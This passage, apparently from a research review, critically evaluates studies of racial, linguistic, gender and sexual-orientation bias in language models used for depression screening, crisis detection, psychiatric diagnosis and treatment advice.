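As a hypothetical example, suppose that in group A these words make up 4% of what people without depression write and 6% of what people with depression write. A model trained on group A might flag anyone above 5%. If everyone in group B uses the words at the same rate, depressed or not, the model flags the whole group when that rate is 6% and nobody when it is 4%. Moving the cut-off would not help, because in group B the words are unrelated to depression.

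Grammar alone may weaken the link between first-person pronouns and depression severity. *Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression* (2025) found no significant association between the two in Korean speech, and notes that Korean speakers often leave out the subject of a sentence. All the patients had bipolar disorder, which may also have hidden the link.

### Black and White users of social media

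Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024), in *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, tested whether the usual language markers of depression work for Black Americans. They recruited 868 English-speaking Facebook users, half Black and half White, with similar ages and genders in both groups. All participants filled in the PHQ-9 and shared their status updates.

More severe depression was associated with more use of "I" among White users but not among Black users, who used "I" more overall. When users' words were grouped into topics, 23 negative topics were associated with depression in the whole sample. For five of these, including worthlessness, self-criticism and despair, the association held only among White users.

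The team then trained separate models on each group's posts, using similar amounts of text, and tested each model on both groups. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual PHQ-9 scores, where 1 would be perfect prediction.

| Posts used for training | Tested on White users | Tested on Black users |
|---|---|---|
| White users' | 0.392 | 0.132 |
| Black users' | 0.204 | 0.126 |

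A correlation of 0.392 accounts for about 15% of the variation in depression scores, and one of 0.132 for about 2%. With 434 people in each group, chance could plausibly move either correlation by about 0.1, which is too little to explain the gap. More surprisingly, the bottom row shows that a model trained only on Black users' posts did no better at predicting their depression, so under-representation in the training data cannot be the whole explanation. The same amount of text was enough to find a pattern in White users' posts, though a larger sample might reveal a subtler one in Black users' posts.

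Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may not show in Black people's language, or that it may show in features they did not measure, such as tone of voice. De Freitas (2024), in *Do "Black individuals" really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, objects that the result may have more to do with Facebook. Posts are public, and people who face racism have additional reasons to keep mental illness out of them. The posts also contain little context, and the study's most advanced language model, BERT, was trained on far less text than current LLMs. De Freitas offers no new data, but the objection is strong. The study by Rai and colleagues is good evidence against screening Black Americans through their public posts, but much weaker evidence about private conversations with a chatbot.

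*Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media* (Aguirre, Harrigian and Dredze, 2021), an earlier study of Twitter, had suggested something similar. The researchers trained models on two datasets, of 950 and 2,800 users, in which half the users had reported a depression diagnosis. They scored the models by F1, which combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct and runs from 0 to 1. They had to combine Asian, Black and Hispanic users into one group because there were few of each.

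In the smaller dataset, F1 was 0.41 for women of colour and 0.77 for White women. In the larger one, women of colour had the best score of any group (0.91) and men of colour had the worst (0.45). The disadvantage may be partly due to chance, since it moved from women of colour to men of colour between datasets. The team also had no record of users' race, so they used a program to infer it from users' words and kept only the cases classified with the most confidence. This probably selected the minority users whose language was most distinctive, which could have exaggerated the gap.

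Training on equal numbers from each group narrowed the performance gap between groups, but mainly by making the model worse for everyone except men of colour. Their F1 rose only from 0.45 to 0.48, while F1 for White women fell from 0.84 to 0.69. Balancing the data to match national depression rates worked somewhat better, with F1 of about 0.55 for men of colour. As in the Facebook study, use of "I" and "we" did not distinguish depressed users from others in some of the minority groups.

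The two studies reached the same finding on pronouns, though they used different platforms and different ways of establishing race and depression. But the evidence is still limited, and *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features* (2026) describes the evidence that race influences these markers as "emerging".

### Depression in the body

Some people describe depression mainly as tiredness, pain or poor sleep. *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?* (Sakai, An et al., 2025) cites a study in which 60% of Malaysian Chinese patients presented with bodily symptoms, compared with 13% of White Australians. A common explanation is that where mental illness carries heavy stigma, a physical complaint is a safer way to ask for help.

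Sakai and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o and four small open LLMs reproduce this pattern. They told each model to answer as a person with depression from the United States, Canada, Australia, Japan, China or India, and to choose one, three or five symptoms from a list of 14, five of which were bodily. Each model answered 100 times in every setting.

In English, the models chose more bodily symptoms for the Asian countries in only 3 of 30 settings. Most differences were tiny because the models chose fatigue and depressed mood whatever the country. When the prompts for the Asian countries were in Japanese, Chinese or Hindi, the results moved towards the clinical pattern in 15 of the 30 settings. The shift was statistically significant only for a small DeepSeek model, and GPT-4o's results moved the other way.

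It is unclear whether a model should pass this test. The contrast between East and West is crude, and Sakai and colleagues acknowledge that it depends partly on whether researchers use interviews or questionnaires. A chatbot that treated every Japanese user's depression as a set of physical symptoms would be stereotyping. Patients need a model that identifies depression as a possibility when someone describes months of exhaustion and headaches without mentioning sadness, which this experiment did not test.

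### Dialect and style

*Finding A Voice* (2025) cites an estimate that 80% of African Americans speak African American English, also called African American Language, and notes that some of its speakers are not African American.

*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) is the classic test of dialect prejudice in language models. The researchers took about 2,000 tweets in African American English and their translations into mainstream English, put each version into a sentence such as "A person who says this tends to be…", and compared how likely the model was to continue with different adjectives. The results were consistent when they used tweets that were not translations of each other, and none of the text in either test mentioned race.

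The 12 models tested ranged from GPT-2 to a 2023 version of GPT-4. The adjectives GPT-4 linked most strongly to African American English were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the prompt named African Americans explicitly, GPT-4's top adjectives were all positive, including "intelligent" and "brilliant". In hypothetical trials where a tweet was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used mainstream English.

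Hofmann and colleagues also found that larger models predicted text in the dialect better, a sign of better comprehension, but showed stronger hidden stereotypes. Training on human feedback made the models' open statements about African Americans more positive but did not clearly change their associations with the dialect. Other departures from mainstream English did not explain the results, so the bias was more than a penalty for non-standard spelling.

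The study tested models that are now obsolete and included no psychiatric task. It had them judge a person's character from one tweet, which is not something support chatbots are asked to do. Still, "suspicious" and "aggressive" are worrying associations for a model that might assess paranoia or the risk of violence.

Evidence from health questions is less clear. Liu and colleagues wrote their simulated mental health questions in up to 48 styles, which varied in features such as formality, capitalisation and reading level. Style changed the treatment advice more than race or gender did, though the direction of the change could depend on the LLM judge. Informal or less educated writing may therefore affect the advice people get, but the study does not establish who is worse off as a result.

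A model that understands a dialect can still answer in a way that offends. *Towards conversational assistants for health applications* (2025) used ChatGPT to write conversations between a health educator who used mainstream English and a heart patient who used African American English. The educator sometimes switched to the patient's dialect, which the paper warns could seem disrespectful.

Vague or coded language also causes problems for these tools. *Between Help and Harm* (2025), an audit of five LLMs, found that all of them handled indirect signs of risk poorly. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) describes a crisis detector tested only on simulated English messages, and says that such datasets need regular updates to capture new slang. These weaknesses can affect anyone, but they probably do the most harm to people who have learned that speaking openly about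 mental illness is risky.

### Detecting risk in other languages

Large models can detect depression and suicidal thoughts in several languages besides English. Raihan, Puspo and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Mental Health*, tested seven LLMs on eight sets of online posts in Arabic, Bengali, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish and Thai. When prompted to reason step by step, GPT-4o achieved F1 scores between 0.84 and 0.95. Ministral 8B, a small open model, scored between 0.21 and 0.51. A clinic that runs a small model on its own computers to protect privacy could therefore get a much worse tool.

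The study had no English dataset for comparison, and its scores do not show which languages are at a disadvantage. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.91 in Bengali and 0.79 in Spanish, although the web contains far more Spanish. The Spanish task may have been harder because of the posts or their labels.

Ma, El Hachem and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison in *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* by using the same calls to Lebanon's national suicide helpline in both languages. They transcribed the calls in Arabic, translated them into English and trained models on 237 of them to recognise high-risk callers, meaning those who had considered a method, intended to act or had a plan. They then tested the models on 60 other calls, 18 of them high-risk. The main English model found 16 of the 18, and the main Arabic model found 12.

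The difference is only four callers, and the team used a different model for each language. The two models ranked callers almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.926 in English and 0.906 in Arabic, and the Arabic model mostly needed a lower threshold for answering "yes". Before the extra training on a few hundred local examples, it had found none of the 18. The large improvement is what one would expect if the main problem was a shortage of relevant data.

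Translating everything into English did no harm in the Lebanese study. Raihan and colleagues found that machine translation usually lowered accuracy, but they had translated posts into English and back, so errors could arise in both steps.

Researchers can also build tools directly for a neglected language. *Finetuning Large Language Models for Automated Depression Screening in Nigerian Pidgin English* (2026) describes such a project in Nigeria, which has fewer than 300 psychiatrists for over 200 million people. According to the paper, the PHQ-9, delivered word for word in English, may feel unfamiliar or culturally out of place to Nigerian patients. Translating the questions alone might not solve that problem.

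Several studies suggest that when models err in other languages, they tend to underestimate illness. In *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity in Patients At Risk* (2025), an LLM rated interviews with people at risk of schizophrenia. Its scores were lower than clinicians' by an average of 1.3 points for English interviews, 4.8 for Spanish and 6.9 for Korean. The patients and countries also differed, so part of the gap may come from how local clinicians scored their patients. In *Exploring biases related to the use of large language models*, Perez-Toro, Dineley and colleagues (2025) also found that accuracy varied between English, Spanish and Dutch speech, even with equal amounts of training data from each. Their models were old, and the speakers' answers averaged only about 30 words.

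### When the language has plenty of data

Language models are trained on a great deal of Chinese text, so differences between their responses in Chinese and English are more likely to reflect learned attitudes than a shortage of data. In *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models*, Xu and Hu (2026) gave GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, a Chinese model, the same material in both languages. They first used questionnaires that measure stigma, with statements such as "Depression is a sign of personal weakness". Both models generally agreed more with stigmatising statements in Chinese. On a scale of 1 to 5 for how ashamed a person would feel about seeking help, GPT-4o averaged 2.86 in Chinese and 2.33 in English.

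The models then rated the severity of depression in social media posts. Overall accuracy was similar in the two languages, at about 45% in English and slightly less in Chinese, but the models underestimated severity more often in Chinese. GPT-4o underestimated the severity of 43 posts only in Chinese and 11 only in English, and Qwen3 did so for 46 and 17. The difference was largest for moderate and severe depression, where underestimating is most dangerous. For mild cases, the lower Chinese ratings were slightly more accurate, because the models tended to overestimate severity in both languages.

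The consistent shift in one direction fits better with attitudes learned from Chinese text than with a weaker understanding of Chinese, which should produce more errors in both directions. Translation could also explain the shift, since the posts were originally in English and may sound milder in Chinese. A second translation method gave broadly similar results, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

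Jia, Lam and Wang (2026), in *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, found a similar shift in advice. They told ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 that a friend had no energy and could not concentrate, then asked them to rate from 0 to 100 how likely each was to recommend a therapist. ChatGPT's average was 81 in English and 72 in Chinese, and DeepSeek's was 70 in English and 46 in Chinese.

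The experiment used a single two-sentence message. It also told the models to answer as people from China or the United States would, so the lower figures may reflect an accurate imitation of local attitudes rather than the advice a model would give in its own role. Even so, a bilingual user who asks in Chinese may get less encouragement to seek help.

In both experiments, the models seem to have picked up attitudes to mental illness that are more common in Chinese text. More Chinese data of the same kind would not correct this and could reinforce it. Neither experiment shows that the models were prejudiced against Chinese speakers, whereas Hofmann and colleagues found negative stereotypes about speakers of African American English.

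### Safe replies beyond English

Recognising a crisis is only useful if the model replies well, and much of the testing of replies is in English. For example, *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 crisis conversations, all in English.

*EMPATH* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) describes a test built for both Mexican Spanish and US English. One LLM plays a person in distress over several turns, and another scores the replies on 19 measures. In one scenario, a woman insists in Spanish that she is fine, just a little tired, but mentions that she has not eaten for three days and has given away her cat. Other scenarios use local phrases such as "ya no le veo sentido" ("I don't see the point any more"). To score well, a model has to notice these signs and offer a Mexican crisis line, and a reply in perfect Spanish that gave only 988, the US number, would fail.

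Chacón Sartori ran the test on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in June 2026. Their overall scores were within 0.74 points of each other on a 10-point scale, but the results include no comparison between Spanish and English. The trial had only 19 conversations per model, one for each measure, and even the steadiest model's score on one crisis measure ranged from 2 to 10 across five runs of the same test. A reliable comparison between languages would need many repetitions of each scenario.

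## Diagnosis and treatment advice from language models

Researchers have tested whether LLMs' diagnoses and treatment advice depend on the patient's race, gender or sexual orientation. When the correct diagnosis is known, they have found no clear racial gap in accuracy, though there is too little evidence to rule one out. They have found larger differences in ambiguous cases and in treatment advice, but mostly in studies whose design makes it hard to trust their estimates of how large the bias is.

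### Interviews with a known diagnosis

Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues (2026), in *When Symptoms Are Not Enough*, compared five LLMs' answers with clinicians' diagnoses for 555 adults. The LLMs read transcripts of interviews in which the adults talked about stressful experiences, how they coped and who supported them, but were not asked directly about psychiatric symptoms. For each person, the LLMs answered yes or no to whether they had an anxiety disorder, major depression, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) or any current mental disorder. Clinicians made their diagnoses separately using the SCID, a structured interview that works through the official criteria for each disorder.

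Because 77.8% of the participants were White, the team combined everyone else, roughly 120 people, into one group. Across all participants, accuracy ranged from 49% to 86%, depending on the model and the disorder. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate each model was for White participants than for the others. A negative number means the model was more accurate for the others.

| Model | Anxiety disorder | Depression | PTSD | Any disorder |
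|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 9 | 7 | 0 | −1 |
| DeepSeek | 15 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 8 | 8 | 0 | −4 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 13 | 3 | 1 | −4 |

All five models in Zhu and colleagues' study were less accurate about depression in non-White participants, by 3 to 8 points, and four were less accurate about anxiety, by 8 to 15 points. The study calls the racial variation modest and non-uniform, which is fair for PTSD and the "any disorder" question but less so for depression and anxiety.

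The team did not test whether these gaps could be due to chance. A rough calculation from the published percentages puts the margin of error at about 10 points for the anxiety gaps and slightly less for the depression gaps. Only DeepSeek's and GPT-5 Mini's anxiety gaps exceed that margin, and with 20 comparisons in the table, chance alone would produce about one gap that large. The agreement between models is also weaker evidence than it would be if each had read different transcripts, because all five read the same 120 or so. If those people were hard to diagnose from what they said, every model would do worse on them.

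Accuracy is also a poor measure here. Only 14.6% of the participants had major depression, so a program that always answered "no" would have been correct for about 85% of them, nearly matching the best model. For anxiety disorders, it would have been correct for 73% and more accurate than all five models. When most people don't have a condition, accuracy mainly reflects how well a model identifies people without it, and accuracy changes with the share of people who have the condition.

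Different rates of depression could by themselves produce a four-point gap in accuracy, as large as GPT-4.1 Mini's. For example, a hypothetical model that detects 40% of people with depression (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 94% of people without it would be 87% accurate in a group where 13% are depressed and 83% accurate in a group where 20% are, even though its error rates are the same in both groups. Sensitivity would have been more informative, but Zhu and colleagues published only accuracy for the racial groups. A sensitivity figure for depression would also have been imprecise, with a margin of error of around 20 points, because at the overall rate of depression the non-White group would include only about 18 depressed people.

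The team also counted keywords in the short explanation that GPT-4.1 Mini wrote before each answer, looking for symptoms, trouble with daily life and what they called protective context, such as coping well or having a supportive family. When the model missed someone with PTSD, its explanation contained 6.3 symptom keywords on average, compared with 4.7 when it identified someone correctly. Its explanations for missed anxiety disorders also contained more protective language. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model often recognised symptoms but gave them less weight when the person seemed to be coping.

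Keyword counts are crude evidence for this. One explanation printed in the paper lists symptoms the participant did not have, and a simple count would apparently treat them as symptoms the model had noticed. The idea still deserves a better test because it suggests how a model could miss more people in some groups without any reference to race. For example, people who keep working through an illness because they have no sick pay may seem to be coping well. Zhu and colleagues did not compare the explanations by race, so whether this happens is unknown.

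### Training cases with changed identities

Pendse and colleagues (2025) ran a counterfactual audit using 97 psychiatric training cases with known diagnoses. They changed the names, pronouns and descriptions to suggest 39 demographic groups, but kept the symptoms the same. Between October 2023 and June 2025 they tested six LLMs, including some designed for medicine. They analysed GPT-4o's answers in more depth because it was the most accurate.

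GPT-4o gave at least one correct diagnosis in 82.8% of cases. Its accuracy did not differ significantly by race or ethnicity, but it was higher for female patients and lower for non-binary ones. These results are better evidence on race than the interview study's, because every group had the same illnesses, so differences in base rates could not distort the comparison.

The lower accuracy for non-binary patients could have several causes. The model may have learned little about non-binary people, or it may have focused on their gender instead of their symptoms. The pronoun "they" could also contribute by making it harder to tell who did what in a case that involves several people. Each cause would need a different remedy.

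"At least one correct diagnosis" is a lenient standard, because a longer list is more likely to include the right one. GPT-4o added diagnoses that were not in the reference answer in 70.3% of cases, so bias could appear in the extra diagnoses even if accuracy were equal across groups. Pendse and colleagues found signs of this. GPT-4o diagnosed antisocial behaviour and cultural bereavement (grief over the loss of one's homeland and culture) only in patients of colour, and used words such as "disruptive" more often for Black men.

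How worrying this is depends partly on how often GPT-4o gave those diagnoses, because a rare diagnosis could go only to patients of colour by chance. If 80% of the altered cases described patients of colour, for example, five diagnoses assigned at random would all go to them about a third of the time. The wording may matter even where the diagnosis is correct. A clinician who pastes the model's reasoning into a patient's notes includes the word "disruptive", and Huang and colleagues found in experiments that derogatory phrases in notes can lead other models to recommend less treatment.

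Training cases may also be easier for an LLM than new patients, because its training data may include published cases with their answers. A model that has memorized the answer is less likely to rely on a stereotype. *Gender Associations in LLM-Mediated ADHD Self-Diagnosis* (Hansen and Kristensen-McLachlan, 2026) reports that the same audit found GPT-4 models sometimes gave diagnoses that the current American manual has dropped, such as paranoid schizophrenia. The models had evidently learned from older clinical writing, which may also reflect the diagnostic habits of its time.

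### Ambiguous eating disorder cases

The most striking racial differences come from cases without a single right answer. McCalla and colleagues gave their eating disorder vignettes to a cheaper and a more advanced model from each of five families: ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral. Half of the vignettes were clear cases of anorexia nervosa, and half were ambiguous. The models had to reply with only the name of the most likely diagnosis.

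The models diagnosed anorexia in almost every clear case, whoever the patient was. In the ambiguous cases, they diagnosed depression in 62% of Black patients and 71% of Latine patients (people of Latin American descent), compared with 24.8% of White patients. The odds ratios in the table compare each group with White patients, adjusting for the other characteristics.

| Patient in the ambiguous case | Diagnosed with anorexia | Odds ratio for a depression diagnosis (95% confidence interval) |
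|---|---|---|
| White | 25.4% | 1 (reference) |
| Black | 15.6% | 6.09 (5.13 to 7.24) |
| Latine | 7.4% | 9.57 (8.00 to 11.45) |
| Asian | 46.4% | 0.50 (0.41 to 0.61) |

All ten models diagnosed depression more often in Black than in White patients, with odds ratios from 2.69 for a small Llama model to 11.72 for Mistral's larger model. Patients with low incomes or limited English were also somewhat more likely to get the diagnosis. Taken at face value, the results suggest that a Black or Latine patient in the early stages of anorexia could be treated for depression while continuing to lose weight. Human clinicians also often overlook eating disorders in patients who are not White, female and affluent.

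#### The missing diagnoses for White women

The results by gender cast doubt on this reading. White women never received a diagnosis of depression in 720 trials. There were equal numbers of White men and women, so the overall White rate of 24.8% means that about half of the White men received it. The paper also reports that Black men's odds of receiving the diagnosis were 0.48 times those of White men, which means roughly a third of Black men received it. About nine in ten Black women must have received it for the overall Black rate to reach 62%.

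The sixfold odds ratio therefore comes entirely from women. Among men, the models diagnosed depression less often in Black than in White patients. McCalla and colleagues warn that the zero makes their estimates for combinations of race and gender unstable, but they regard the overall racial odds ratios as stable. The sixfold ratio may be statistically stable, but it averages opposite effects in women and men, so it doesn't describe either group.

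If the clinical text was the same for everyone, it led ten models from five developers to diagnose depression in about nine in ten Black women and no White women. A stereotype that strong is possible, but none of the other audits of psychiatric diagnosis described here found anything close to it. An error in assembling the vignettes could produce the same pattern if some groups received a text that sounded more like depression.

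The paper includes two quite different ambiguous descriptions. One points towards an eating disorder, with a patient who seems preoccupied with monitoring food and worries about gaining weight. The other points towards depression, with a patient who has a poor appetite, flat mood and social withdrawal, and denies any preoccupation with food or weight. McCalla and colleagues wrote the vignettes in three styles and say that every group received all three, with identical clinical text within each style. If so, White women's vignettes also included the second description, and it is hard to see why none of the ten models called it depression.

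The team says that a script inserted the clinical text and that all 1,152 vignettes are in a public repository. Comparing the ambiguous texts across every combination of race and gender would show whether the models or the materials caused the pattern. Without that comparison, the odds ratio of 6.09 is weak evidence about how LLMs treat Black patients.

#### One answer and few texts

Even with identical texts, requiring a single answer would tend to exaggerate differences. If a model judged anorexia slightly more likely than depression for one patient and slightly less likely for another, the two patients would receive different diagnoses. A clinician who asked for a ranked list would see the same two conditions near the top both times. McCalla and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that some intake systems and triage chatbots require a single category.

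The narrow confidence intervals are also misleading. The models gave 5,760 answers to ambiguous vignettes, but those vignettes apparently used only three clinical texts, one in each style. As with Young and Matthews's pain cases, testing more models on the same few cases does not show how the results would change with different cases.

It is also unclear which patients the models misdiagnosed. Depression is a reasonable diagnosis for the patient with low mood and no concern about weight, so the misdiagnosed patients in that case may be White women. Black and Latine patients would be worse off in the case of the patient who worries about gaining weight.

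The models were also fairly old. The team collected most of the answers in October 2025, but the most advanced models they tested from OpenAI and Anthropic were GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and they also tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku. They left out GPT-5 because they had built their software around the previous generation, and Gemini because they could not get reliable access to it. More advanced models were not consistently less biased than cheaper ones, so newer models might not be less biased either.

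### Treatment plans that change with race

A model can give two patients the same diagnosis and still recommend different care. Bouguettaya, Stuart and Aboujaoude (2025), in *Racial bias in AI-mediated psychiatric diagnosis and treatment*, looked for this in ten cases covering five diagnoses. They asked Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and NewMes-15 (a version of Llama 3 adapted for medicine) for a diagnosis and treatment plan.

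Each case came in three versions. The neutral one did not indicate the patient's race, the second gave the patient a name associated with Black Americans, and the third used the same name and stated that the patient was Black. The models gave 120 answers in total. A clinical psychologist and a social psychologist compared the answers across the three versions and scored each for bias. *Schizophrenia Diagnoses By Large Language Models Show Highest Likelihood Of Racial Bias*, a news summary, reports that the scale ran from 0 to 3, with 3 the most biased.

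Most of the bias scores for diagnosis were 1.5 or below, which Bouguettaya and colleagues describe as minimal bias, although 1.5 is the middle of the scale. Scores were higher for treatment plans. TechTarget's *Racial bias evident in psychiatric recommendations by LLMs* reports that most models scored 2 or more on treatment for schizophrenia and anxiety. NewMes-15 had the highest bias scores overall and Gemini the lowest.

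Some of the changes could matter to a patient's care. ChatGPT and NewMes-15 left out medication for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) when the case said the patient was Black, but included it when race was not stated. Claude suggested guardianship, in which someone else makes decisions on the patient's behalf, for depression only when the case said the patient was Black. Gemini put more emphasis on cutting down alcohol for anxiety only when race was stated. Guardianship is the most troubling suggestion because it would take away a patient's legal rights, and depression rarely calls for that. The alcohol advice is harder to judge because it may be sensible for anyone with anxiety, in which case the patient whose race was not stated got the worse plan.

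Treatment plans may vary more than diagnoses simply because they involve more choices. A diagnosis has to fit a list of criteria, but a plan can include or omit dozens of things, which leaves more room for both stereotypes and chance. The study collected 120 answers, one from each of four models for each of three versions of ten cases. Because each model answered each version of a case only once, the study cannot separate the effects of stereotypes from chance.

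If a model mentions medication in 80% of its plans for a case, regardless of race, then in 16% of pairs of plans the first will mention it and the second won't. Dozens of pairs, each plan with many parts, would include some alarming differences even if the model had no racial bias. Repeating each prompt 20 or 30 times would have shown how much the plans varied by chance.

The study also had no White patients, so it cannot show whether Black patients get worse plans than White patients. A model might change its plan when a case states any race, perhaps because the detail suggests that race is medically relevant. Another weakness is that the raters had to compare the three versions, so they probably knew which patient was Black. People looking for bias may see it in an ordinary difference between two plans.

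The study is therefore useful mainly as a warning that these models could produce very different treatment plans for the same illness, which an audit of diagnoses alone would miss. It cannot establish how often race causes such a change or which model is safest.

### When more care does harm

Mahmud Omar's team at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York avoided some of these problems in a much larger test, published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. The team gave nine LLMs 1,000 emergency department cases, each with 32 variations in the patient's background, and collected more than 1.7 million answers, according to *Study flags demographic bias in medical advice from leading AI models* (Iversen, 2025). Most of these patients would not have come to the hospital for psychiatric care, so the study tests when models bring up mental health unprompted.

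*Mount Sinai flags AI bias in clinical decision-making*, published by Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the models recommended mental health assessments for LGBTQIA+ patients six to seven times more often than was clinically indicated. With so many cases, a few unusual vignettes are unlikely to explain this. The ratio alone does not show how many patients were affected. If an assessment was indicated for 1% of patients, the models recommended it for 6% or 7%, and if it was indicated for 10%, they recommended it for 60% or 70%.

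Extra assessments could arguably benefit people who often struggle to get care. Some LGBTQIA+ groups, such as transgender veterans, are at higher risk of suicide. A doctor who knows this might reasonably ask one more question about mood, even if the patient came in with a broken wrist.

A higher risk justifies extra attention only in proportion to that risk. If 40 of 1,000 LGBTQIA+ emergency patients need a mental health assessment, a model that recommends assessments at six and a half times the indicated rate would recommend 260, and at least 220 of them would be unnecessary. If doctors would otherwise have overlooked half of the 40, the extra recommendations could help up to 20 people. Whether that is worth 220 unnecessary assessments depends on what an assessment involves. A short questionnaire that the patient can decline is a small burden, but a psychiatric consultation can add hours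 to a hospital visit and take a scarce clinician away from someone in crisis.

Patients could also get worse care for the problem that brought them in, because a doctor who has just read a recommendation for a mental health assessment may be quicker to attribute chest pain or breathlessness to anxiety. The record of the assessment could also affect later care. Young and Matthews cite an audit of emergency triage, based on patients' outcomes, in which models changed patients' priority in harmful ways in response to a psychiatric history, but not in response to race, language or insurance. An assessment is not a diagnosis, but a later model may still treat it as a psychiatric history.

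Biased recommendations can also damage patients' trust. Someone who mentions a same-sex partner and is then sent for a psychiatric assessment may conclude that the hospital regards being gay as an illness. They may not mention the partner next time, even when it matters for their care. An audit that scored more care as better care would miss all of these harms.

The same study found that the models recommended CT and MRI scans more often for patients with higher incomes. This could also mean either that poorer patients were recommended too few scans or that wealthier patients were recommended too many. An audit needs an independent judgement of what each patient required to distinguish between the two, so comparing recommendations with clinically indicated care is more informative than only comparing groups with each other.

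### Gender and ADHD

A patient's identity sometimes changes a model's answer in the opposite direction from the familiar stereotype. Clinicians diagnose ADHD more often in boys and men, and tend to recognise it later in girls and women. Women with the diagnosis are more likely than men to have mainly inattentive symptoms, such as losing track of tasks, although recent studies of adults find that men's and women's symptoms are more alike than clinicians used to think. A model that learned the older view might associate restlessness with men and forgetfulness with women.

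Hansen and Kristensen-McLachlan tested this in GPT-4o with a word-association task. They gave the model a first-person sentence about an ADHD symptom, based on posts in a Reddit forum, and asked it to match the sentence to one of three options: "women", "men" or "basketball". They included "basketball" to check whether the model was answering sensibly. In another version, they replaced "women" and "men" with first names, such as Kristin and Shawn. They compared the answers with the proportions of men and women in a sample of 2,257 adults with ADHD rather than with an even split.

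When the options stated gender explicitly, GPT-4o generally associated the symptoms with women more than the clinical figures would predict. When the options were names, its answers were either nearly even or close to those figures. Hansen and Kristensen-McLachlan suggest that explicit gender words may trigger an overcorrection learned from training meant to reduce bias, while names reveal the model's default behaviour. The experiment cannot confirm this because it did not compare versions of the model with and without such training. But it adds a psychiatric example to Tonneau and colleagues' finding that labels and names can lead to different conclusions about bias.

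The result is weak evidence of whether GPT-4o would miss ADHD in women. The task concerns who is likely to have a given symptom, while a diagnosis depends on how likely the illness is in a given person. A model could associate forgetfulness mostly with women and still give the same diagnosis to a man and a woman with the same symptoms. The clinical figures are also an imperfect standard, because they come from people who already had a diagnosis and leave out women whom clinicians had missed. No psychiatrist or psychologist checked the sentences.

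Sexual orientation gets less attention than gender in this research. Hansen and Kristensen-McLachlan cite one study that changed the gender of the patient and the patient's partner in published eating disorder cases. The study found biases related to both gender and sexual orientation in the models' assessments.

### Null results

*Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) is a systematic review of 24 medical studies published up to July 2024. It reports that 22 of them found bias, including 10 of the 11 that examined race or ethnicity. The reviewers warn that these proportions may be inflated because journals are less likely to publish negative results.

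The count for race also seems too high, because the review's own summary table describes three of the 11 studies as finding no significant racial bias in what they measured. Ito and colleagues compared GPT-4's diagnostic accuracy across racial and ethnic groups, Hanna and colleagues examined the tone of GPT-3.5's medical writing, and Andreadis and colleagues tested GPT-4's diagnoses. Andreadis and colleagues did find that GPT-4 recommended urgent care more often for older people, which may be why the reviewers counted their study as one that found bias.

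Few of the 24 studies concerned mental health. One of them, by Elyoseph and colleagues, found no discernible gender bias in how GPT-4 and Google's Bard recognised emotions. Omar and colleagues included many kinds of task, from writing recommendation letters to generating images, so the share of studies that found some bias is a poor guide to how often a model would misdiagnose a patient. The null results on diagnosis are consistent with an audit by Pendse and colleagues, which found no significant racial difference in GPT-4o's accuracy.

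The most thorough null result comes from outside psychiatry, in Young and Matthews's audit of pain treatment across six model families. The few differences that remained significant after they corrected for the comparisons within a single model favoured Black patients. Pain is a reasonable comparison because, like depression, it has no laboratory test and must be judged by interpreting the patient's account. But stereotypes about who exaggerates pain may have little to do with stereotypes about who is psychotic or depressed.

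Fifty of the cases in that audit came from Q-Pain, an earlier set whose creators had found significant differences in treatment between groups in GPT-2 and GPT-3. Newer models showed no detectable difference on largely the same cases. This suggests that newer models are less biased, but the two teams used different prompts and analyses, and the newer audit could not rule out moderate differences in opioid decisions.

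Other recent tests are less reassuring. Young and Matthews cite a test of 12 LLMs on 4,806 paired medical questions, in which accuracy differed between demographic groups by 3 to 19 percentage points. They also cite a preregistered test of hiring, lending and medical triage in which none of 36 planned comparisons between names was significant after correction. In that test, switching between asking the model to rate people and asking it to rank them affected the results as much as changing the names did. Because different methods give such different results, a single audit is not enough to establish whether a model is biased.

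### The newest models

The newest model in these psychiatric comparisons between groups is GPT-5 Mini, a small model well behind the best now available. Fong and Esposito (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of GPT-Based Large Language Models*, tested the more recent GPT-5.1 on 46 psychiatric cases with known diagnoses, and two clinical psychologists judged how close its answers were to those diagnoses. Fong and Esposito wanted to compare models, prompts and ways of presenting a case, not groups of patients. Researchers could use the same materials to test for bias by changing the patients' identities and running the cases again.

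Results from radiology hint at what such an audit might find. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* describes a test of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 286 difficult cases, each presented with eight combinations of race and sex. With a basic prompt, the researchers found ten significant differences in accuracy between groups. In four of the ten differences by race, the models were less accurate for Black patients. The researchers found no significant differences when they asked the models to reason step by step.

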